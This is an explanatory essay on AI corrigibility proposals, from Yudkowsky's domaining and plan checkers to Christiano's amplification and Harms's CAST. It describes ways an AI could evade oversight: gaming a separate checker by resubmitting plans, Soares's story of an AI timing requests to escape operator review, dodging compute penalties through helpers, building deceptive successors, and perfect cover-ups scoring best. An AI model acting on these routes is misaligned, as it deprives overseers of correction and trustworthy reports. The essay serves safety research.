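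The subagent requirement is hard to reconcile with domaining, because the broom must know about both helpers and Mickey to choose a helper that Mickey can stop. Yudkowsky asks only that most searches stay within one subject, so designers could make an exception here. But the exception would allow the kind of reasoning he warns about, and one mistake there could affect every helper the broom makes.

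Another contributor to the 2022 thread proposed a similar limit based on location. The system should avoid reasoning about, affecting or optimising anything outside a small region of space and time. The region shouldn't contain the user, other people, the system's own hardware or other powerful agents. The contributor admits that these rules conflict, because a system can't avoid accidental effects outside the region unless it thinks about what is there. The contributor suggests choosing problems for which the conflict doesn't arise, and having the system report an error when it does. People would also have to do the checks that a system without a model of people can't, so its plans would have to make sense to them.

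This contributor avoids the question of obedient subagents by telling the system not to outsource work to other agents. Arbital's definition of corrigibility permits the same solution. Under that definition, an agent must either keep the larger system corrigible when it builds subagents or modifies itself, or have no preference for doing either. An agent that builds no subagents doesn't need to understand them. These limits make the system less useful, and the contributor expects that a system that followed the whole list would probably do nothing directly useful at first.

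### A checker outside the search

An agent that thinks only about filling a bucket won't notice that its plan will rot the floor by next winter. Yudkowsky would have a separate component check the finished plan for such effects and answer only yes or no. For example, it might check whether a solution designed to work within a day will have effects over the next year, and raise a warning if so. This component can be allowed to look further ahead than the planner and have somewhat more cognitive power, because the machine doesn't use its answers to shape any plan. Yudkowsky insists that the checker must not be the same algorithm as the one that searches for plans.

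Some arithmetic shows why the answers shouldn't go back into the search. Suppose nine in ten of the plans that appeal to the broom are harmful. The checker approves every harmless plan, but it also misses one harmful plan in twenty. If the broom submits one plan and gives up after a warning, the chance that it carries out a harmful plan is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. If it keeps submitting new plans until one passes, the chance rises to

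$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1}\approx 31\ \text{per cent}.$$

A broom that learned which harmful plans the checker misses could do even more harm. People can cause the same problem by rerunning the machine after each warning until the warnings stop. The contributor who proposed the small region similarly cautions designers that repeated attempts may select for systems whose failures are harder to see.

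Harms objects that two separate components can both miss a danger that a single system would notice. In his example, which he calls cartoonish, one component thinks only about designing cars. It puts into each car an AGI that can itself design cars and will conspire with the other cars once people are driving them. The component doesn't check whether this could cause an irreversible disaster, because that question is outside its subject. A separate impact checker does look for such disasters, but it has no access to the designer's thoughts and doesn't detect the AGI in the car. Harms grants that separation lets developers limit each component in a different way and gives them more chances to catch bad reasoning before it spreads through the machine.

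The objection is particularly serious for subagents, because the dangerous part of the car is an agent and neither component has enough information to consider whether that agent would accept correction.

Merging the components would let the system see the danger, but it could then also use everything it knew about dangers and warnings to find a plan that scored well, which is the problem Yudkowsky wants to avoid. A one-way connection might be better, where the checker could read the designer's reasoning but the designer couldn't see the checker's. This goes beyond what Yudkowsky proposes, but it would fit his principle of conceptual legibility, that the machine should think in concepts its operators could describe briefly. The checker would still need to know enough about agents to recognise one inside a car.

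### A price on thinking

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's challenge with a list of fifteen items that he wrote in about 40 minutes. He sorted them into tools against the pursuit of resources and survival, tools against unbounded reasoning, traps, oversight, and ways to make the system understandable. In one trap, the agent loses utility if it disturbs certain objects unrelated to its task, and it doesn't know which objects they are. To limit reasoning, he would penalize computation itself by subtracting utility for every bit-flip (a change to a single binary digit) in the system. The penalty could be very small at first and then rise steeply.

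A penalty on thinking addresses the danger that an agent will keep thinking, and look for more computers to think with, because a little more thought always improves its plan slightly. Suppose that $k$ steps of thinking gain the agent $1-2^{-k}$ units of utility and incur a penalty of $0.01k^2$ units.

| Steps of thinking | Gain | Cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
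| 2 | 0.750 | 0.04 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.09 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.16 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.25 | 0.719 |

The fourth step would add 0.0625 to the gain but 0.07 to the penalty, so the agent stops after three. Unlike Yudkowsky's limit of five minutes, a penalty on thinking lets the agent think for longer when more is at stake. If the gains were a hundred times larger, the agent would think for nine steps. The penalty therefore works best together with bounded utilities, because the designers then know how large a gain it has to outweigh.

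Kulveit penalizes bit-flips "in the system" but doesn't say whether a helper on another computer belongs to the system. If it doesn't, the limit on the agent's own reasoning seems to give it a reason to create a helper without that limit. Kulveit doesn't discuss this case, but the incentive follows from the numbers above. Suppose the agent needs two steps to write a helper, which then thinks for ten steps without penalty. The gain is about 0.999 and the penalty is 0.04, which leaves 0.959, well above 0.785. The agent would still do better by delegating if writing the helper took four steps.

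Penalizing each helper separately wouldn't remove the agent's motive to divide the work. Because the penalty rises steeply with each step of reasoning, the agent can reduce the total by using helpers, provided that the work divides cleanly. The penalty for six steps is 0.36 in one agent but only 0.06 if six agents take one step each. The designers would have to penalize the total amount of reasoning and decide what counts toward it. If the agent puts its question to a person or a commercial AI service, most of the thinking happens outside the agent. This problem is similar to Armstrong's difficulty in defining a subagent.

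Someone else in the thread suggested limiting what the AI produces. People would ask it for a program that solves a slightly more general version of their problem, withhold the details that identify their own case, and run the program on that case themselves. A penalty on complicated programs would encourage the AI to write something narrow instead of another general reasoner. The penalty limits the program's size but not how much reasoning it does, since a few lines of code can start an enormous search.

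A penalty on computation may also affect how an agent thinks. According to a reply to Kulveit in the thread, the quickest way to answer familiar kinds of questions is to look up the answers in a table. The most general way is to simulate whatever process produces the questions, which takes vastly more computation. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to look up answers. This could make it safer, since looking up answers is a poor way to invent a trick against its operators. But it would also make the agent worse at judging unfamiliar cases, such as a new kind of subagent.

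### How a blocked thought comes back

Some developers hope to train an AI never to think about deceiving people. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) argues that this becomes much harder as an AI gets better at general reasoning. In Soares's story, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has given the AI internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception.

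The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what could go wrong. It finds that long messages have led to long delays, and estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that this one will block the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because the operators are reading the long messages and rejecting many of them. The AI doesn't know this, because its developers kept the rejected cases out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to avoid interruptions. Its training prevents it from considering how to escape review, but it can still consider how to avoid a delay.

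In one line of reasoning, the AI finds that the delays depend on the message's length and novelty, and that they seem to have something to do with the operators. The blocking mechanism then stops this reasoning. Another part of the AI, which monitors its thinking, treats the stoppage as a fault and applies a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network in which some points stand for operators and some numbers for how carefully they check. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The mechanism doesn't react, because it has never had to recognise deception in this form. The AI then translates the solution back into ordinary terms, notices that it already had all the knowledge it needed, and starts to investigate why it couldn't think of this directly.

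Every step in the story is also useful for other tasks. The AI uses networks to play strategy games and route messages too, so training it never to restate a problem in another form would make it much less capable. In Soares's view, the trouble comes from a fact about the world: deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its current aim. A general reasoner has many ways to discover and use such a fact.

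Soares sees at least two solutions. Developers could build an AI for which the fact is false, so that it could think as hard as it liked about deception and conclude that it shouldn't deceive. Or they could make sure that it never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage, which would take a very good understanding of how the AI thinks. He says that developers would probably want to whitelist the subjects it thinks about, have it alert them whenever a clever new combination of ideas sharply raises its expected success, and employ many competent people to review those combinations.

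Soares calls his story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to think this way. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked him why the AI's nearest way around the obstacle would be an abstract network and not something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair. The argument doesn't depend on the network, but it assumes that the AI keeps looking for a way forward after its first line of thought has failed, and a mild optimizer might stop at that point.

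The story counts most directly against blocking particular thoughts. Strict domaining would stop the AI from applying its strategy-game methods to a laboratory problem, though the AI would lose some of its problem-solving ability. Behaviorism looks weaker here, since the AI evades review using only statistics about which messages cause delays on which days, without a detailed model of the operators' minds.

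An AI could also get round the block by creating another agent. In a footnote, Soares imagines an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for its task and writes a second AI, which turns out to be deceptive. The first AI's mechanisms for detecting and stopping deception wouldn't prevent it from leaving them out of the second, because leaving them out is not itself deceptive. He therefore thinks it is worth studying how to make an AI want to copy its own limitations into its successors. This is harder in one respect than the 2015 requirement on subagents, because the limits concern the AI's own thinking. The AI would have to know what they are and why it should preserve them, even though some of them are there to stop it from thinking about those matters.

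*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a real case in which a blocked outcome came about by another route. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied. After each mutation he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop multiplying there, and start again after their release. The case supports Soares's more general claim that a useful way round a barrier can emerge without anyone or anything intending to deceive, but it doesn't test his account of reasoning, because the organisms did no planning.

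### Leaving a subject out of training

An AI that has never learned a subject may not need a mechanism to stop it from thinking about it. One contributor to the 2022 thread proposed a related safeguard, minimal transfer to unrelated tasks. If designers need an AI only to prove theorems, it shouldn't be able to learn to model human behaviour or predict biological interactions. They could test for this by giving the AI many small datasets from unrelated tasks, and would prefer one that learned little from them.

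*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles this test, though it wasn't about corrigibility. It tested whether leaving certain biological texts out of training would make it harder to misuse language models that anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a second program in the final phase to keep harmless documents, and removed about 5 per cent there.

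O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test gives a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing, so the researchers had the models judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

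They also trained the filtered models on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still resisted learning it far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Such suppression usually fails within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also undid the main rival method but had no effect on the filtered models. By the standard of the 2022 proposal, the filtered models' transfer to the missing subject was low.

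The protection failed when the model was given the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant abstract. The rival method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and access to the abstracts. An agent that can search the web could therefore recover much of what its designers filtered out.

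This weakness might even be useful to designers who want domaining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The same arrangement could give an agent knowledge of only the subjects its task needs. It would work only if the agent couldn't get the withheld knowledge elsewhere, such as from a helper with web access.

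The experiment used models that were small even for 2025 and weren't trained to follow instructions or act as agents. The tests measured what the models remembered and what they could extract from a passage, but not whether a capable reasoner could work out a missing subject from neighbouring ones, as Soares's argument implies it could.

Filtering doesn't seem to become less effective as models grow, at least for factual knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens, which did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. Across a hundredfold range of model sizes, they found that filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. They also found that developers can still align such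 models in the medical domain. Ignorance of a subject therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning how to behave when the subject comes up, so developers may be able to train a narrow agent to defer to people on matters it doesn't understand.

Filtering training data has worked less well for preventing bad behaviour than for limiting knowledge. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model can't easily learn a precise fact without seeing the few documents that contain it, whereas a general tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text. Resistance to shutdown looks more like a tendency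 than a fact. Even if designers removed every mention of off-switches from the training data, a paperclip maximiser could still work out why it should avoid being switched off.

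## Christiano's systems built from many limited assistants

Christiano's plan limits how much any one part of the system does but leaves every subject open, unlike domaining and filtering, which keep an agent away from certain subjects. Many short-lived assistants each work on a small question, and the system's ability comes from how they divide the work. An assistant that passes on part of its question is using subagents, so the requirement that subagents be corrigible applies at every step inside the system, as well as to anything the system builds.

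### A tree of consultations

The plan grew out of a thought experiment that Christiano described in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as the most precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, not as something to build. The consultations have to end somewhere, because if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer fits the definition.

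Suppose a city asks Hugh whether it can reopen an old bridge. He asks three copies of himself about the piers, the expected traffic and the past inspections. Each copy splits its question into three more, and the splitting continues until there are four levels below Hugh. The tree then has

$$1+3+9+27+81=121$$

nodes, each of them one copy of Hugh with one question. If each copy thinks for 15 minutes, the answer takes about 30 hours of thought, although it could arrive after 75 minutes if the copies on each level work at the same time.

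Mistakes add up quickly in such a tree. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 1 per cent chance of error for each copy, independent of the others.

| Levels below Hugh | Copies, including Hugh | Hours of thought | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 121 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 364 | 91 | 97% |

An error won't necessarily spoil the final answer, because it may not matter or the copy that receives it may notice it. But if the city wants at most a 1 per cent chance that any error goes uncaught in a tree of 121 copies, checkers have to catch all but about one error in 120. A check that catches nine errors in ten reduces the chance from 70 per cent to 11 per cent, and a second check of the same quality reduces it to about 1 per cent. This works only if the second check tends to catch what the first one missed. Copies of Hugh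 are poor at checking each other, because a bad argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can copy Hugh, so Christiano's practical plan replaces the copies with trained models. It alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answers quickly and without help. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, then

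$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)).$$

Suppose $A_0$ answers as Hugh would on his own. Hugh with three calls to $A_0$ does the work of a tree with four nodes, and $A_1$ learns to imitate the result. If every imitation is perfect, $A_2$ matches a tree of 13 nodes, $A_3$ one of 40 and $A_4$ one of 121. Hugh never has to run the whole tree. He spends 15 minutes on each training example, and his helpers become more capable with every round.

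Christiano hopes alignment can pass from one round to the next. Developers would never have to align a very powerful model from scratch, because the system overseeing each new model would be nearly as capable as the model itself. But real imitations are imperfect, and any fault in $A_1$ affects the answers that $A_2$ learns from.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) explains that Christiano's plan aims only to match the ability of a known, unaligned machine-learning method. Christiano doesn't claim that the resulting agent would never do anything catastrophic, or that it could safely design successors.

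### An agent that serves short-term preferences

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017), which shares its title with the 2015 paper, describes what the finished agent should aim at. This agent, which he calls act-based, tries to satisfy its principal's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be corrigible. When the principal presses the off-button, the agent turns off because that is what the principal wants, so it needs no compensating reward to balance its incentives. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the principal would say they were with each possible action, and chooses accordingly.

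Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the plan, was unsure how anyone would define "short-term". Christiano explained that he meant something closer to making the principal money while leaving them in control of the company and its profits, rather than narrow orders such as starting a car company.

An act-based agent has to know something about people, but Christiano thinks a rough model is enough to predict that they want the off-button to work and don't want to be lied to. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it would mislead somebody, it should find predicting the principal's objection much easier than inventing the deception. He also expects these predictions to improve as agents become more capable. By contrast, an agent that defers to its principal only because deferring serves their shared long-term values could become an adversary as soon as its values differed slightly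 from the principal's.

One reader objected that a principal might approve every step in a long series and still hate the result. An act-based agent has some protection against this, since its principal also prefers to avoid unpleasant surprises. But this works only if the agent or the principal can see where the steps are leading, which is hard for an assistant with 15 minutes and one small question.

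### A broad basin of attraction

Christiano argues that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its principal's preferences, whereas most agents would build successors that share their own, including any mistakes in them. Even if a corrigible agent knows its principal's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the principal would want it to understand them better. Designers therefore only need to get close enough to the target that the agent and its successors will move closer by themselves. Christiano describes the range of starting points from which this happens as a broad basin of attraction.

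The basin would limit how much error builds up over generations of agents. For example, if each generation copies the one before and adds one unit of error, the error reaches 10 units after ten generations. If each generation also corrects half of the error it inherits, the total never reaches 2.

If an error damages the agent's willingness to defer, the correction stops and no later generation will restore it. Christiano admits that some small changes to a mind would do this, and that designers have to make such changes unlikely. Another worry is an agent that behaves corrigibly only until it has a chance to do otherwise. He replies that this agent was never in the basin, and that developers need other methods to find it, such as searching for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour or inspecting the model's internal workings. The basin argument is about gradual drift, so it does little to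 rule out an agent that was deceptive from the start.

Christiano expects corrigible agents to want corrigible successors, but he doesn't claim that his system could design them safely. These positions are consistent, because an agent can want a corrigible successor without knowing how to build one. The utility-indifferent agent of the 2015 paper had no motive to make its successors corrigible, while a system of very limited assistants might have the motive but not know how.

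### Is corrigibility a crisp category?

In 2017 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50–50 chance that some clean concept of corrigibility exists that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. A year later, in a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that if a useful concept existed, nobody had defined it precisely, and that no known training method could reliably produce corrigibility.

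Christiano gave a reason for optimism in 2022, when Yudkowsky asked readers for a list of corrigibility principles. He thought a list was the wrong approach and wrote instead about a cleaner who accidentally breaks a valuable vase.

| What the cleaner does | How the owner rates it |
|---|---|
| Reports the accident | Well |
| Clears up and doesn't mention it | Less well |
| Makes a weak attempt to hide it, and denies it if asked | Badly |
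| Buys an identical vase and lies so well that the owner never suspects | Best of all |

A small deception fails and lowers the agent's rating, while a complete one succeeds and raises it. The behaviours that score well fall into two groups with a gap between them, and Christiano calls this kind of distinction crisp. The same happens when people ask an agent to turn itself off. An agent that resists and fails gets a low rating, but one that overpowers its operators can't get a low rating from them. The gap exists because people try to regain control when they notice that something is slightly wrong. If the gap is real, a learner can draw the line almost anywhere inside it, so even a rough idea of what it means to keep people informed and in control might be enough.

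A crisp distinction is easier to learn, but learning it doesn't ensure that an agent behaves honestly. Training on the owner's ratings would favour the perfect cover-up. Christiano considered the hope that training would start with honest behaviours and be unable to reach dishonest ones, but he didn't expect this to work robustly. He also couldn't define a measure of distance between behaviours that would separate the two groups.

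One reply in the discussion connected Christiano's picture with Yudkowsky's principles. An elaborate cover-up usually requires many changes to the world, so limiting the agent's side effects would make the bad group harder to reach. Limited scope could then support corrigibility even if the agent didn't understand why.

### How much each assistant sees

Saunders distinguishes two versions of Christiano's plan, which differ in how much an assistant may see. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can read as much of the material as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, each assistant accepts only messages from a fixed, limited set, though it can pass other material along without looking at it.

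The narrow version defends against attack. The bridge's inspection records might contain a misleading argument or a threat that would turn any copy of Hugh against the city, and the first copy to read it could pass it on to others. The risk grows with the number of copies and the amount they read.

If the set of messages is small enough, the developers can check it in advance. Christiano guessed that $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and that $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^8$ two-word messages. At one message a second, Hugh could answer them all in a little over three years, but $10^{30}$ would take him far longer than the age of the universe. Saunders observes that developers could replace a narrow overseer with a table listing its response to every message. Anyone who doubts that many such tables could do a job together should also doubt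 that narrow oversight can.

Christiano prefers the narrow version, though he thinks other methods might make wide oversight secure. Saunders warns against combining the advantages of both, because wide oversight feels familiar and could be tried straight away, while Christiano considers the narrow version most likely to work.

Narrow oversight loses the judgement that comes from seeing the whole task. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compares corrigibility with translation. A good translator can't write down everything they know about a language, and can use much of it only when they see a whole sentence rather than two words at a time. A person trying to be helpful likewise builds a picture of the user, works out what the request means, and weighs the user's wishes against the need to keep the user in control. Wei Dai doubts that these skills survive when each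 assistant sees only a fragment of the work, and expects the resulting system to be overly literal and to miss its own misunderstandings.

Dividing a task into small pieces can also hide manipulation. If one assistant has to find a shorter word for "unsafe" and another has to put the good news first, neither can tell that together they are misleading a mayor about the safety of a bridge. Seeing only a small piece of the task protects the assistants from corrupting arguments, but it also prevents them from objecting to the plan.

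The system could try to recover the missing knowledge by studying books or asking people outside it. Wei Dai replies that this brings back the original choice, because large pieces of information could corrupt whoever supplies or receives them, while small pieces leave out too much. And if the system learns corrigibility from outside, it is unclear what advantage the system has over ordinary machine learning.

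Christiano responds with a less demanding standard for corrigibility. Wei Dai imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would disapprove. Christiano calls this a failure of competence that a capable agent should avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to keep the user from correcting it, or if it weakened the usual means of correction. He thinks designers have a better chance of preventing such deliberate acts than of preventing every misunderstanding.

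Saunders doubts that one design can be both competent and resistant to corruption. Assistants who see a lot may be competent but vulnerable to corruption, while those who see little may do harm through ignorance even if they never aim at a bad result. He isn't sure that any middle position gives enough of both qualities.

### Dividing a question corrigibly

Narrow assistants also have to divide questions without removing the principal from them. Suppose an assistant wants to know what its user would like it to do. It might ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. Saunders and Christiano both consider this division incorrigible. Whoever receives the second question gets a description of somebody's values, which is probably slightly wrong, and searches for the action that scores highest. The question doesn't include the fact that the user might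 want to correct the description.

Christiano would ask what to do given a best guess at the user's values, because this wording leaves room to learn more before acting. Similarly, an assistant should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make toast, not just the fastest way, or for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks, worked out at the same time. If an assistant reasoning backwards from a goal reaches the step of making sure that a person can't interfere, it should notice that the step is bad.

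All of this requires assistants to recognise an incorrigible question when they are about to ask one. Saunders concludes that narrow oversight needs more preparation than wide oversight, because people would have to work out beforehand how to divide tasks corrigibly, which would require a clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone had. The design still requires difficult reasoning about alignment, but moves it from the assistants to the people who write their instructions, who may be well placed to do it.

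### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky made the most general objection in 2018. He asks readers to imagine kind, honest people who operate the parts of a mechanical computer by writing symbols according to rules. If none of them understands the program, their kindness has no effect on what it does. A tree of assistants may be in the same position when it solves a problem too hard for any one assistant. His example is a group of people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop work when the day ends. He doubts that they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some cleverer reasoner. Nobody in the group could then tell whether the method was being used for good or bad ends.

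Christiano agrees that an organisation of aligned members can itself be unaligned. He argues that systems go wrong because something inside them searches for results that people don't want. He would start with weak assistants that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding a harmful search, and then repeat. He also thinks that people who each have little time will eventually reach good enough answers together.

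The reply identifies the extra premise the plan needs but doesn't explain how anyone in the tree would notice if it failed. A harmful search could be spread over hundreds of innocent questions. Christiano later called combining agents without introducing incorrigible optimization "tricky", and said he could see why somebody might think it contained the whole problem. Each assistant in the tree is also supposed to be corrigible to whoever asked it the question, so the city benefits only if each assistant's immediate superior has the right motives, all the way up to Hugh.

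AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, uses search to improve on the moves its network suggests, then trains the network on the result, much as in amplification and distillation. Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so training corrects the program when its search goes wrong. A tree of assistants has no such outside check and can rely only on its own evaluation of its answers.

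Yudkowsky is equally doubtful about distillation, because checking that a program solves Rubik's cubes is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would add no hidden behavior, but only a very powerful AI could imitate anyone exactly, and its makers would already need to trust it. Christiano doesn't rely on exact imitation. He wants the more capable system from the amplification step to oversee the new model with some access to its internal workings, and he wants separate methods that keep the model from failing disastrously on unusual inputs. He called both problems hard and said he would largely give up on the plan if either proved impossible. Harms, who would train an agent for corrigibility directly, regards such recursive designs as brittle and unproven.

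### From Ought's experiments to language models

Both men treated the division of thought as partly an experimental question. Ought, a research organisation, was studying it in 2018 under the name factored cognition. Its experiments concerned wide oversight and tested whether people could solve a difficult problem by delegating pieces of it. An example is whether a group could solve an exercise from a mathematics textbook if each member had only 15 minutes with the book and none knew the subject. Saunders thought that a failure would count against narrow oversight too, since narrow assistants have even less to work with. A success would be a first step, because it might then be possible to divide each piece again.

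Christiano reported an informal trial of a related method, debate, in which two debaters make opposing claims to a judge. In the trial, they argued about a picture that the judge couldn't see. One debater might say that it showed a cat because the ears were pointed, then support that with a claim about two lines and the angle between them. If the disagreement came down to a single pixel, the judge could look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter replied that the method works only where people can explain the difference, but most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

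Alignment researcher Beth Barnes described debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) as another way of using the tree of questions that HCH implies. Debate can take much less work because the judge follows only the branch on which the debaters disagree. In the bridge example, that would mean five questions instead of 121. But the judge relies on the debaters to find the branch containing the mistake.

Language models later made it possible to try the same structure without a human Hugh. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to reason about its inputs and then trained it on the conclusions. A commentator compared this to amplification and distillation, and suggested that sceptics could now look for cases where the gains stop or the alignment fails. Other work focuses on supervising single steps. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions process-based supervision (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) and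 MONA (Farquhar et al., 2025). The paper concludes that goals that look at most one step ahead are often corrigible but reduce performance, and that these techniques recover only part of the loss.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) goes further and uses language models to do research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Good results would show that models can help with this problem, which would lend some support to Christiano's hope that each generation can help align the next. Testing Yudkowsky's objection would require a different experiment, in which every assistant does something harmless while the whole system misleads its principal, and researchers check whether any of the assistants can detect the deception.

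## Harms's corrigible agent, which must reason about its own flaws

In 2024, Harms proposed Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), with an overview in *0. CAST*. He would build an agent that understands corrigibility and has it as its only goal. By his definition, a corrigible agent cautiously regards itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. The agent may be as generally intelligent as its makers can make it, but Harms expects it to keep its projects small because large ones would be harder for its principal to correct.

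### Corrigibility as the only goal

Earlier researchers mostly tried to add corrigibility to an agent that already had a useful goal, such as curing cancer. Harms thinks this is fragile because the useful goal gives the agent a reason to resist changes to that goal. Suppose developers train an agent to be both ethical and corrigible, but its idea of ethics comes out slightly wrong. The agent may hide the error from the people who would fix it, believing that this is ethical.

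He has a similar doubt about agents like Christiano's, which are corrigible because their principal prefers it. In his example, a principal would value a superior copy of the agent at 100, but an attempt to make one has a 40 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible mistake worth −100. The opportunity is brief and the agent can't ask anyone. The expected value of trying is

$$0.6\times 100+0.4\times(-100)=20,$$

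so an agent that maximises its principal's preferences makes the attempt. Harms's agent does nothing, unless the principal has already ordered the copy and confirmed that they understand the risk. It might not even do the calculation, since nobody has cleared it to make copies.

Harms argues that an agent that cares only about being correctable can still be useful for other tasks, because an order is itself a correction. He explains this with stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. Cora has the powers of a genie and works as a household servant, which Harms admits would be an extremely reckless way to use such a machine.

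### Cats, factories and the rest of the world

When Prince tells Cora to draw cats, she treats the order as correcting her mistake of not drawing cats. If she ignored even one order, he would have less power over what she does. After some hours it occurs to her that a factory could produce more drawings. She rejects the idea because a factory built by mistake would be large and hard to undo, whereas Prince can just tell her if she should have built one. She then realises that he may have wanted only a few pictures, and goes to ask.

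Cora also notices that people all over the world are dying and that Prince surely cares about many of them. But trying to save them would have large, unexpected consequences and take her beyond where he could easily correct her. She mentions the thought to him, in case it is a mistake to let them die, and leaves the decision to him. In Harms's account, then, mild optimization and limited scope both follow from a single aim, whereas Yudkowsky lists them as separate principles.

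However, Cora has these limits only by default, and they last until Prince lifts them. For example, Cora builds a computer-chip factory when Prince orders one. In Yudkowsky's machine, the limits are part of the design.

Cora's aim can also widen the scope of what she does. In another story, she notices that Prince's concern for poor people distracts him from correcting her. She considers raising money for them by trading shares or stealing, but rejects both as too likely to have unintended consequences. Instead she begins research and writing that could make him rich, until he restricts what she may work on. Harms counts this as corrigible behaviour. But an agent that wants more of its principal's attention has a stake in almost anything else that occupies the principal, and here only Cora's caution keeps the project small.

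Harms also lists a downside of narrow attention. Prince leaves more and more physical work to Cora and becomes inactive and unwell. Cora considers each chore separately and doesn't notice the pattern until the harm is visible.

### What a corrigible agent has to understand

Cora thinks a great deal about herself. She keeps a journal of her thoughts for Prince, rereads it while imagining what he would correct, and studies corrigibility and the process that created her in case either contains an error. When her ideas about medicine grow too complicated for Prince, she warns him that he may become unable to correct them. She proposes to teach him some biology, write a book about her views, and then forget some of her more unusual beliefs and adopt mainstream ones. She waits for his agreement before making these changes to her mind, because she might otherwise magnify a flaw that he couldn't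 see.

Prince suggests that Cora copy herself to speed up work on the chip factory. She resists at first, since any mistake in her thinking could multiply. When he insists, she checks three times that he understands the danger, then makes the copies and tests each one for general flaws and for corrigibility to Prince.

Harms doesn't present his reasons for all this as a formal argument, but they amount to the following:

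1. A fully corrigible agent must tell its principal from the rest of the world.
2. It must recognise manipulation, including its own.
3. It must look for flaws in itself.
4. It must check that any agent it creates is corrigible.
5. Each of these tasks involves reasoning about minds or about alignment.
6. So an agent barred from such reasoning cannot be fully corrigible.

Harms warns against making an agent corrigible to an input channel or to whoever has the password, because it makes no sense to be honest with a keyboard. The agent must also distinguish between Prince, its principal, saying "shut down" and Prince explaining what it should do when he says "shut down". An off-switch requires much less understanding. The 2015 model contains a button and an observation, and an agent could obey the button without knowing who had pressed it. Correction through conversation therefore requires the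 agent to understand its principal, but shutdown alone does not.

Recognising Prince needn't involve much reasoning about minds, either. Harms thinks it is no harder than recognising cars, though impostors make it riskier. Further reasoning can create harder cases. In one story, Cora begins to distinguish Prince's memories, values, social identity and legal identity, and "what Prince wants" becomes ambiguous to her. She treats the ambiguity as a warning sign, and when Prince can't follow the philosophy, she offers to write down her thoughts and shut down. An agent with limited reasoning would probably not have run into this problem.

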